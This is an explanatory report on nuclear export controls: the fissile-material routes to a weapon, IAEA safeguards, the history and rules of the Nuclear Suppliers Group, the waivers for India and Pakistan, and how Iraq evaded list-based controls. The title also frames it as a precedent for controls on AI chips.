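# Nuclear supply controls, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and latent capability, compared with controls on AI chips

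## What does a nuclear weapon need, and where can its supply be blocked?

Under nuclear supply controls, states that make nuclear goods refuse to export them or export them only on conditions. The controls cover the material inside a bomb, the plants that produce it, and the equipment those plants run on. Most date from the 1970s, when supplier governments began to agree on common lists of goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the best known of the bodies that keep such lists. A refused sale seldom makes a weapon impossible, but it can make a weapons programme slower and easier to notice. The state may still end up with latent capability, the means to make a weapon without having made one. Since 2022 the United States has applied broadly similar export controls to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them, so the nuclear record is an obvious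 precedent. How far it applies to chips depends on what the nuclear controls could act on, starting with what a weapon physically requires.

### Why material matters more than design

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call this production the most difficult step in building a weapon. The record of detected violations supports this view. Carlson (2022), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region*, counts six states that international inspectors have found in breach of their obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six worked secretly on technologies that produce fissile material.

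The remaining work is called weaponisation. It includes design and modelling, tests with conventional explosives, and specialised electronics. This engineering is demanding but hard to control. As Carlson points out, a state can do much of it in secret, and many of the activities have innocent explanations when seen in isolation. Design knowledge also spreads through documents and people.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days from plutonium or HEU metal, one to three months from plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium below 20% enrichment. The IAEA is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that every necessary plant already exists,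 that the state has rehearsed the processes, and that the non-nuclear parts are built and tested. A beginner would take far longer. Inspectors and exporters concentrate on the material because once a well-prepared state holds it, others have little time to react.

### The enrichment route

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors commonly run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, the IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and "weapons-grade" usually means about 90%. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so an enrichment plant has to use their slight difference in mass.

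Most plants now enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. A single centrifuge achieves too little to be useful, so operators connect many in cascades, in series to reach a higher enrichment and in parallel to get more output.

A new programme on this route needs uranium, a chemical plant to convert it into hexafluoride, and centrifuges. It can try to buy complete centrifuges or make its own, which requires strong, light rotor materials, precision machine tools, bearings, vacuum equipment and suitable power supplies. Some of these items are useful only in a nuclear plant, while others are dual-use goods that a non-nuclear factory might also order.

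Civil and military enrichment use the same machines, which is a problem for exporters. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, calculate that a plant sized to fuel one large power reactor could instead produce about 565 kg of uranium enriched to 90% in a year, enough for about twenty bombs. A government that wants such a plant can say it needs a secure fuel supply, and the economic argument against it is weak. Buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper, but Wood and colleagues estimate that paying three times the market price for enrichment would add less than 10% to the final cost of nuclear power.

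### The reactor and reprocessing route

Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Chemical separation works because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The difficulty is handling the fuel, which is so radioactive that operators must work behind heavy shielding.

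The plutonium route therefore requires different supplies, starting with a reactor, its fuel and, for some reactor types, heavy water. It also requires shielded cells, remote-handling gear, and chemical equipment that withstands both acid and radiation.

Carlson regards reprocessing as more troublesome than enrichment because a reprocessing plant in normal operation produces weapon-usable material, or a mixture from which plutonium is easy to extract, and usually has a substantial stock on hand. An enrichment plant in normal civil operation produces material that can't be used directly in a weapon, and its operator would have to change something, visibly or in secret, to make HEU.

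A state might also acquire the material without using either route, for example by diverting imported research-reactor fuel or by theft. The quantities available this way are mostly small, though Carlson notes that imported fuel containing plutonium could be enough for a small arsenal. Suppliers therefore put conditions on the material as well as on the plants.

### Measuring material and effort

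Inspectors measure whether there is enough material for a weapon using the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU. A tonne of separated plutonium, a modest stock by industry standards, is therefore 125 significant quantities.

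The IAEA's "significant quantity" is a planning figure that allows for losses in manufacture and determines how often inspectors must visit (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). People often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency, which is already short of money, would need much more funding. The official threshold therefore reflects budgets and diplomacy as well as physics.

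For enrichment there is a second measure, the separative work unit (SWU), which expresses the effort of separating isotopes. It is not a unit of energy. The physicist Paul Dirac arrived at the underlying idea in 1941 by assigning a value to uranium at each level of enrichment. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in. Uranium leaves in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, or tails, so the sum is

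SWU = (product × V of product) + (tails × V of tails) − (feed × V of feed)

One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so it weighs about 27.8 kg in all. Suppose the feed is natural uranium, at 0.711% uranium-235, and the tails contain 0.3%. The uranium-235 in the feed must equal the total in the product and tails, so each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or roughly 218 kg, of feed.

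| Stream | Uranium-235 | Mass of uranium | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 90% | 27.8 kg | 1.758 | 49 |
| Tails | 0.3% | 6,039 kg | 5.771 | 34,856 |
| Feed | 0.711% | 6,067 kg | 4.869 | 29,541 |

Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives 5,364 SWU, which agrees with the 5,360 that Barzashka and Oelrich publish. Producing enough HEU for a first bomb therefore takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU.

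How long that takes depends on the machines. The standard example of an early centrifuge is Iran's IR-1. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts its output at about 0.8 SWU a year. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, found an average of 0.9, and data cited by the Washington Institute show some IR-1s reaching 1 or slightly more. For the example above, 5,000 machines would need about 13 months at 1 SWU a year each, or about 16 months at 0.8. "Roughly a year" is therefore a fair but slightly low estimate, and it excludes breakdowns and the time it takes to build the plant.

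Better centrifuges and a stock of partly enriched uranium both shorten the wait considerably. Iran Watch puts the later IR-6 centrifuge at 6 to 10 SWU a year, although the upper end is based on Iranian claims. Breakout time (the time from a decision to build a weapon to having enough fissile material for one) can be much less than a year because a state may start with uranium that is already partly enriched.

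### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors can see

The legal basis for these controls is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office), which opened for signature in 1968. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They agree not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them. All other parties agree not to make or acquire any, and to accept safeguards (accounting and inspection by the IAEA) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce fissile material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material concerned.

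The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its parties to build enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty mentions neither technology. According to Carlson, the negotiators expected that only a few advanced states would ever master them, and British officials warned their American colleagues about the centrifuge but failed to get the draft changed. A party may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA. It may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) describe states that aim to come within months of a weapon without ever unequivocally breaking the treaty.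 India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Safeguards inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, and use seals, cameras and samples to check that nothing has moved between inspections. Wood and colleagues stress that the system cannot itself stop a diversion of nuclear material, but is supposed to reveal one early enough for governments to act. Its coverage depends on the agreement in force. Most states have full-scope safeguards, which extend to all their peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* records that the IAEA applies safeguards only to specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only to facilities it selects from those the government offers in the five nuclear-weapon states.

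Even full-scope safeguards leave gaps. The full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so they don't cover mines and ore mills, although states that have accepted an additional protocol must also report on those. Hidden plants are even harder to monitor. Iraq's secret programme had no obvious links to its declared one and escaped detection for years.

Verification depends on access. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told member states that inspectors had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months and had lost track of its uranium enriched to 60%, as Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026) reported. Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so membership alone gives other governments little information about where the material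 is. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that withdrawal was on the Iranian parliament's agenda in October, and a senior member was still demanding it in mid-November, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

### What makes a good chokepoint

Export controls can cover some of what inspectors miss, if they apply to the right goods. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that no buyer can avoid and that few suppliers control. How effective a control is at a chokepoint also depends on whether the goods are hard to copy, whether their use is visible, and whether they are consumed or at least countable.

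Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but there is more than one way to make it. A state that cannot buy a reprocessing plant may turn to centrifuges, so a control on one route is only as effective as the control on the other.

Few countries can supply a complete plant. Carlson's table for 2022 lists at least fifteen states with working enrichment: the nine with nuclear weapons, plus Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Far more countries can sell machine tools or parts such as vacuum pumps, and their exporters may not know what the buyer is building.

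The centrifuge has damaged the controls most through copying. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs at Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium, and took them home to Pakistan. His network later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Blueprints were not always enough. Iraq's centrifuge effort, which began in 1987, floundered until several German engineers helped. Practical skill proved hard to copy, but a state that has acquired it keeps it after the sales stop.

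Facilities vary just as widely in how easy they are to detect. Reactors are conspicuous, and so were the older gaseous-diffusion plants, which used hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push uranium gas through barriers and drew about 10,000 watts per square metre. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a catering business, and the building looks like any other factory.

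The last property is how far an item can be controlled after it is sold. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and HEU and compare the amounts with the records. Reactor fuel gets used up, so the customer has to buy more, and the supplier keeps some influence as long as no one else will sell it. Inspectors can also count centrifuges, but only if they are given access. Iran has kept the IAEA from monitoring its centrifuge production since early 2021, and by 2024 the British, French and German governments were saying that the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were. Centrifuges also don't need replacing with every load of uranium, so a supplier who refuses the next shipment does not stop the ones already running.

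## How did the Nuclear Suppliers Group arise, and what do its rules require?

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with heavy water from the United States. The test showed how little suppliers can do about equipment they have already delivered without conditions. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history that draws largely on British government archives, Stewart (2025) explains that the CIRUS sale carried no safeguards, partly because Canada and India agreed on it before the IAEA existed.

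Canada and the United States had both asIndia for promises of peaceful use, but the promises could be interpreted in different ways, and India called its device peaceful. According to Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Canada's 1954 agreement may have allowed such a device, while the American agreement on heavy water ruled it out. In 1970 the US State Department had told its embassy in India that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive would amount to developing a weapon. India went ahead anyway, and because CIRUS was not under safeguards, no international inspectors tracked the plutonium.

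### What the treaty left out

The export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, did not define which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared" to make fissile material. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen supplier states, some of them only prospective parties to the treaty, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. This group, known as the Zangger Committee, drew up the first trigger list, which set out the nuclear goods that could be exported only under safeguards. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, buyers had to promise not to use the goods in an explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same terms if they re-exported them.

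The main gap in the Zangger Committee's coverage was France, which sold nuclear technology abroad and had a contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. France had not joined the treaty and thought it discriminatory to tie exports to it. Because the committee existed to interpret the treaty, its conclusions did not apply to France. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told British colleagues that this link to the treaty had made the committee's approach unacceptable to some important exporters, and that broader wording might have been wiser. The committee's list was also short, because it included only what all members could accept. Tropepi (2026), speaking on behalf of the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, reminded the treaty's review conference that the clause behind the list covers neither design information nor dual-use goods.

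### The London meetings, 1975 to 1977

The idea of a new group came from a discussion between US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff on 31 July 1974. To improve the chances of agreement, the United States invited only the main suppliers: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 and tried to keep their work secret. France made clear from the start that it would not help create an institution.

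Stewart found that the suppliers agreed on most of the guidelines quickly. By late 1975 the draft required buyers' governments to assure suppliers' governments that they would not use the exports for nuclear explosives, and to protect material and plants against theft. The buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. Suppliers would exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology and control the resale of what they had sold. The guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. One of Britain's aims in the negotiations was to protect its own status as a nuclear-weapon state, and Stewart thinks the other weapon states probably had the same aim.

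The seven suppliers disagreed about requiring full-scope safeguards. If a supplier asks for safeguards only on the goods it sells, a buyer can import a reactor under inspection, learn from running it, and build another plant that no inspector visits. Full-scope safeguards would cover the second plant too. In 1975 British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and thought two more would agree if France did.

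France refused to require full-scope safeguards. Its officials were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win business by being lax, but they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Britain suggested instead that any facility handling safeguarded material should itself come under safeguards. American officials doubted that this would work, but hoped France would dislike it enough to accept a compromise requiring full-scope safeguards only for buyers of the most sensitive technology. France accepted the guidelines around 28 November 1975, without any full-scope condition.

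The group then grew to fifteen governments, including Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland. At a meeting on 20 and 21 September 1977, the members decided to publish their guidelines, because press leaks had made secrecy awkward and companies needed to know the rules they had to follow. The IAEA issued the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, which is still their document number.

### Fourteen years without a full meeting

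The members did not hold another full meeting until March 1991. In its official history, reissued as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group says it "was not active" between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place.

Stewart attributes the gap in meetings to France and the United States. President Carter took office in January 1977 determined to stop the spread of reprocessing, and his administration moved the issue to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". French officials saw little to gain from further meetings and expected developing countries to conclude that the suppliers were ganging up on them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to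 keep meeting.

Stewart argues that the regime was incomplete until 1992, rather than working from the 1970s as is usually thought, because it lacked a full-scope condition, controls on dual-use goods, and any regular way to share information about suspicious buyers. He doesn't dispute the group's considerable early achievement. Within about three years, Cold War opponents and France, which was still outside the treaty, accepted a common list and common conditions. Earlier historians had concentrated on this period. By Stewart's account, William Burr's 2014 article covers American efforts to coordinate the suppliers, and Isabelle Anstey's 2018 article covers how the Zangger Committee and the London group agreed their trigger lists.

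Some cooperation continued without meetings. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), an article in *Strategic Trade Review*, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as working together on nuclear exports throughout the Cold War. For example, when a West German exporter used false declarations to send Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan, both governments pursued the case.

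It is harder to say whether regular meetings would have slowed any weapons programme. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were buying. Britain suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for inverters, a type of power supply, for centrifuges, and it eventually approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. But some of Stewart's own evidence suggests that the London group might have been the wrong forum for dealing with Pakistan even if it had been meeting. British officials were wary of involving the Soviet Union, which might have exploited the issue in its relations with Pakistan, and they knew that France preferred informal contacts. When Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in 1981, it took them to the Zangger Committee, which had more members and a firmer legal basis.

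### The reforms of 1992

The suppliers had a reason to meet again after the discovery that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had used dual-use imports in a secret weapons programme. They already knew of the problem, but Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, credited the Gulf War with creating the political support for an early agreement. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had also called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and for consultation on goods that the treaty's wording did not cover.

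By then France had dropped its objection. It told the others by March 1991 that it was ready to accept the full-scope condition, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. The United States and Germany already applied the condition under their own policies, so the new rule standardised what most members were doing.

At a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992, the members adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists two exceptions. A supplier may still export what is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility, and the rule does not apply to agreements or contracts made on or before 3 April 1992. Russia and China later used both exceptions more broadly than other members thought proper.

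The Warsaw meeting also approved separate guidelines for dual-use goods, with a list of 67 categories. Members agreed to meet at least once a year and to notify each other when they refused a licence. They could not agree on anything stricter than "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to Stewart, that subject stayed on the agenda for much of the next two decades.

### How the rules work today

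The guidelines still have two parts, which differ mainly in how much of the buyer's nuclear programme must be under safeguards (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, 2022).

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1978 | 1992 |
| What it covers | Goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, nuclear material, and enrichment and reprocessing equipment | Dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and lasers |
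| Safeguards required | Full-scope | Only on the nuclear activity or facility that will use the goods |

Both parts also cover related technology and software. The trigger list in Part 1 gives examples, so a government can treat an unlisted item as covered if it was specially made to process, use or produce fissile material. The dual-use list is narrow and covers only the items it names. Its entries set technical thresholds because members want to control goods that matter to a weapons programme without requiring licences for ordinary factory purchases.

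Even when a buyer has full-scope safeguards, a supplier should approve a Part 1 export only if it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The group adopted this principle in 1994, and it allows a supplier to refuse a treaty member that it distrusts. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a catch-all control, which lets governments block exports of unlisted goods that they suspect may be used for weapons.

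The rules call for extra caution with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed at the NPT review conference list a general paragraph on sensitive exports and a separate one for each technology. The rules don't ban these exports outright, but a buyer must promise not to pass such technology to a third country without the original supplier's consent. In 2024 the members finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, and Tropepi reported that they saw no need to change the arrangements.

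Each member government still licenses exports under its own law. If a company applies to export a machine tool on the dual-use list, for example, its government decides, and the group does not vote on the application. A government that refuses sends the other members a denial notice, and they are not supposed to approve the same transfer without consulting it first. This is meant to stop a buyer from trying one supplier after another until one agrees. The system works only if notices arrive in time, and in the early 1990s delays in circulating them led members to start work on a computerised system.

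The group has 48 participating governments and takes all decisions by consensus. It has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the documents, and the United States runs the information-sharing system. The members agree changes to the lists each year, and the IAEA publishes the consolidated text every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. Some changes are very specific, such as one from 2025 that adjusts the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, and adds helium to the entry.

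The guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national law. NTI notes that the group has no formal way to enforce them. If a member breaks the rules, the others can object and apply diplomatic pressure, which they have done with limited success.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

Russia was the first to test the 1992 condition, when it planned to sell power reactors to India, which did not accept full-scope safeguards. Russia argued that a 1988 bilateral agreement exempted the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for the reactors. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Russia never provided that proof, and the sale went ahead.

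In 2001 Russia also shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, this time relying on the exception for safety. The Arms Control Association notes that 32 of the 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. Russia suspended supplies in 2004 but resumed them in 2006, and few members objected. By then the United States was seeking an exception for India.

The US and Indian governments announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation in 2005. The United States saw India as a strategic partner and a counterweight to China, but it could not sell reactors to India unless the group changed its rules. American officials first considered asking for an exemption that would depend on specific criteria, but the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell nuclear equipment to India, then insisted on a one-off exception.

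On 6 September 2008, after the United States pressed the states that had objected, the group agreed by consensus to let its members sell India goods from both lists for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, even though India's military facilities remain closed to inspectors. The members took note of several Indian commitments, including separating civil from military facilities, maintaining a moratorium on nuclear tests and tightening export controls. They also agreed to report approved transfers to one another.

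China responded by expanding its trade with Pakistan. When it joined the group in 2004, it had already sold Pakistan two reactors at Chashma. It told the members that it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors but did not mention plans for more. In 2010 it announced two further units, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and argued that an earlier bilateral agreement covered them. The United States formally contested the claim, and China, like Russia before it, produced no contract. In May 2010, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had described the country's nuclear export controls as stringent in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010).

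At a 2011 workshop that included officials from 30 member governments, participants warned that the group's credibility would suffer if it reached no understanding with China. But some doubted that such a small trade justified the effort of negotiating an exception for Pakistan, according to *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011). The members stopped pursuing the matter collectively, and China went on to build more reactors at Chashma and Karachi. In November 2024, Hibbs wrote that the exports were continuing and that China still claimed to have concluded all the supply agreements before 1992.

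The Chinese sales are a clearer breach of the group's rules than India's imports, which the group formally permitted. But Pakistan could reasonably ask why a rival with the same safeguards gap received an exception. The waiver also made it harder for the United States to present the full-scope condition as a principle that applied to everyone.

### The deadlock over membership

India applied to join the group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. Under the group's 2001 membership criteria, belonging to the NPT or an equivalent treaty is only one of several factors that members "should" consider. That leaves some room to admit a state outside the treaty, and France had belonged to the group for years before it joined the NPT.

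Accounts differ on who blocked India's admission to the group in 2016. The Arms Control Association says that every member except China was willing to admit it. Reuters, in *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*, cited diplomats who also named New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents. These accounts may describe different stages of the campaign, since American lobbying appears to have persuaded most of the other objectors to drop their opposition by the end of the year. China's opposition hardened over the same period.

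China asked for criteria that would apply to all states outside the NPT, which would in principle have helped Pakistan. Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, tried to find a formula for admitting India and got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later, but the effort failed. In January 2019 China said that India would have to sign the NPT before joining. India could sign only by giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises no new nuclear-weapon states, and the same requirement would keep Pakistan out. The Wire reported that the group's 2019 plenary again ended without a decision.

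China is no longer the only member resisting the admission of India or Pakistan. Hibbs found in 2024 that a significant number of members in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want to admit either country at that point, although some of their governments officially supported India. Some doubted that India would cooperate as a member, because officials had found it difficult to work with India in other export control groups. Pakistan had little record of administering nuclear trade controls, and members also had to consider its continuing trade with China.

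By mid-2026, the group still had 48 members, and India was still collecting statements of support for its membership. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* covered one from Slovakia. Another came from Australia in July, together with an arrangement for long-term uranium exports to India under IAEA safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026).

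As the uranium deal illustrates, India can wait for membership because the 2008 waiver already gives it access to foreign fuel and reactors, and the members could withdraw the waiver only by consensus. Hibbs cites officials from member states involved in planned reactor projects in India, who see its liability terms for nuclear accidents, not its position outside the NPT, as the main obstacle to those projects. Membership would add prestige and a say in the rules, including a veto.

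### Is the group a cartel?

Many non-nuclear-weapon states have called the group a cartel. They accepted the NPT partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the group's exporters then added conditions that were not in the treaty, without giving buyers a vote. The early guidelines also exempted the weapon states from rules they had helped to write. India made a similar complaint for three decades and saw the group as a way for rich countries to keep technology from poor ones.

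The group replies that it neither limits supply nor decides collectively on licences. It says, in an account published by the IAEA, that it has refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals have involved states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most members are major importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as other buyers. The guidelines are public, and any state may adhere to them without joining the group.

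This is a good answer to the economic charge. A commercial cartel restricts output or fixes prices, whereas the group's members compete for reactor contracts and sometimes compromise their own rules to win them. The figures on refusals are harder to judge, because they come from the group itself and its meetings are confidential. The complaint about who makes the rules is stronger than the group's reply suggests. A state that adheres to the rules without joining the group gets no vote on them. The 2008 waiver also gave India, which had never joined the NPT, nuclear trade on easier terms than the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members, which must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

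## How do governments stop goods that are on no control list?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, like the national lists before it, covers only the goods it names. A determined buyer can order a grade slightly below the listed one, or choose a process whose equipment nobody has thought to list. Iraq did both in the 1980s. UN inspectors investigated its programme on the ground after the 1991 Gulf War, and according to *Preventing Illegal Exports*, no other country's secret procurement has been so visible to outsiders.

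### Iraq's electromagnetic route

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, Iraq's French-supplied research reactor. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of inspection findings, describes how Iraq then decided, after some debate, to rely less on foreign suppliers and take its nuclear programme underground. The main result was a secret effort in electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than the uranium-238. The United States had used this process in the 1940s and then abandoned it as uneconomic.

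Iraq benefited from pursuing an older enrichment technology. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains that most of the information about it was unclassified, and that the main separation equipment, the machine tools and the software were not on suppliers' nuclear export control lists. Suppliers were watching for parts for newer enrichment technologies.

Iraqis directed the programme, which FAS calls largely indigenous, but it relied heavily on foreign materials. According to exportcontrols.info, six European companies supplied more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets, and a Finnish firm supplied about 800 tonnes of copper conductor. Iraqi officials worried that the copper was specialised enough to reveal the programme, but the firm appears never to have voiced any suspicion. They settled for graphite just below the grade that needed an export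 permit.

Some purchases came with plausible paperwork. In December 1988 an American manufacturer agreed to sell Iraq six high-voltage power supplies. The official end-use letter listed their uses as heating equipment, radio-frequency generators and testing. The company accepted this explanation because it fitted the equipment's general specifications, although five of the six also met the requirements for uranium separation. A Yugoslav state company built the first production plant, at Tarmiya, under a contract worth over $100 million. Its staff believed that the site would make heavy military equipment, and they could not enter the buildings after handing them over.

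Foreign governments learned of the electromagnetic programme only after the war. By then Iraq had spent the equivalent of four to eight billion dollars on it, FAS estimates. Iraq said it had made only about half a kilogram of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%, and neither of its two plants had begun industrial production. FAS expected each plant to make enough for one bomb a year, but exportcontrols.info puts the planned output of one of them, Tarmiya, at 10 to 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium feed, roughly half a significant quantity. Iraq could have more than tripled that output by using low-enriched uranium instead, which it tried and failed to buy from Brazil.

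Controls did more damage to Iraq's work on laser enrichment. FAS reports that export controls and voluntary refusals by several suppliers "severely hampered" this work by denying Iraq critical equipment. In 1987 Iraq downgraded the project, which was also badly coordinated, and moved key staff elsewhere, notably to the electromagnetic programme. The controls and refusals therefore helped to staff a programme that suppliers were not watching.

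### How licensing failed

Many other Iraqi purchases did need licences, and the US Department of Commerce granted them. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyses a list of these approvals that the department released in March 1991. Between 1985 and August 1990, Commerce approved 771 licences for exports to Iraq worth more than $1.5 billion. The interagency group that reviewed nuclear-related exports saw only 24 of them.

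In November 1986 the Defense Department warned Commerce that a large Iraqi site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles. The organisation running the site received eight licences for American computers, seven of them after that warning. When the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq in early 1989, Commerce stayed away, saying its "judgment might be contaminated".

The Wisconsin Project campaigns for tighter controls, and a list of approvals does not prove that a given machine ended up in a weapons plant. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, drew more cautious conclusions in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994). The report covers eight countries of concern, including Iraq, in fiscal years 1988 to 1992. Of 24,048 approved licences, 1,508 were for organisations involved in, or suspected of, making nuclear explosives or the material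 for them. GAO thought the approvals raised the risk of the goods supporting a weapons programme, in some cases significantly, but had no evidence that the goods had done so.

Licence records also miss purchases made through third parties. A declassified CIA assessment, *Iraq's Nuclear Program*, describes how Iraq used West European intermediaries to obtain American goods.

A New Jersey company feared that a sophisticated furnace it was selling to Iraq could help a nuclear weapons programme. US Commerce Department officials told the company in 1989 that it needed no licence, according to press reports cited by the Wisconsin Project. The White House blocked the shipment in June 1990, after Pentagon officials heard of it and intervened.

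### How a catch-all control works

British officials faced the same difficulty in the 1970s over Pakistan's search for inverters. One official described "grey area" goods as those "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field". Officials would have harmed British industry if they had treated every export as suspect, but sensitive goods would have got through if they had accepted every plausible story. Stewart found that in October 1978 a trade official, despite misgivings, accepted that the only practicable way to stop the sale was to put inverters under export control. Britain then approached five countries that it believed made inverters and six more that it thought could make them.

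A catch-all control bases the licence requirement on the use or the user instead of a list of products, so an ordinary pump can need a licence for one customer but not for another. The US nuclear version grew out of procedures that Congress required in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. According to GAO, an exporter must obtain a licence for any item that it "knows or has reason to know" will be used in certain nuclear activities, including making weapons, separating isotopes, reprocessing and producing heavy water.

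A company that receives an order for an unlisted machine should first ask whether the order makes sense for the buyer. GAO mentions a customer that had ordered far more switching equipment than it needed. If the company knows of a forbidden use, it must hold the goods and apply for a licence. Under current US regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of such a use, and a company cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts.

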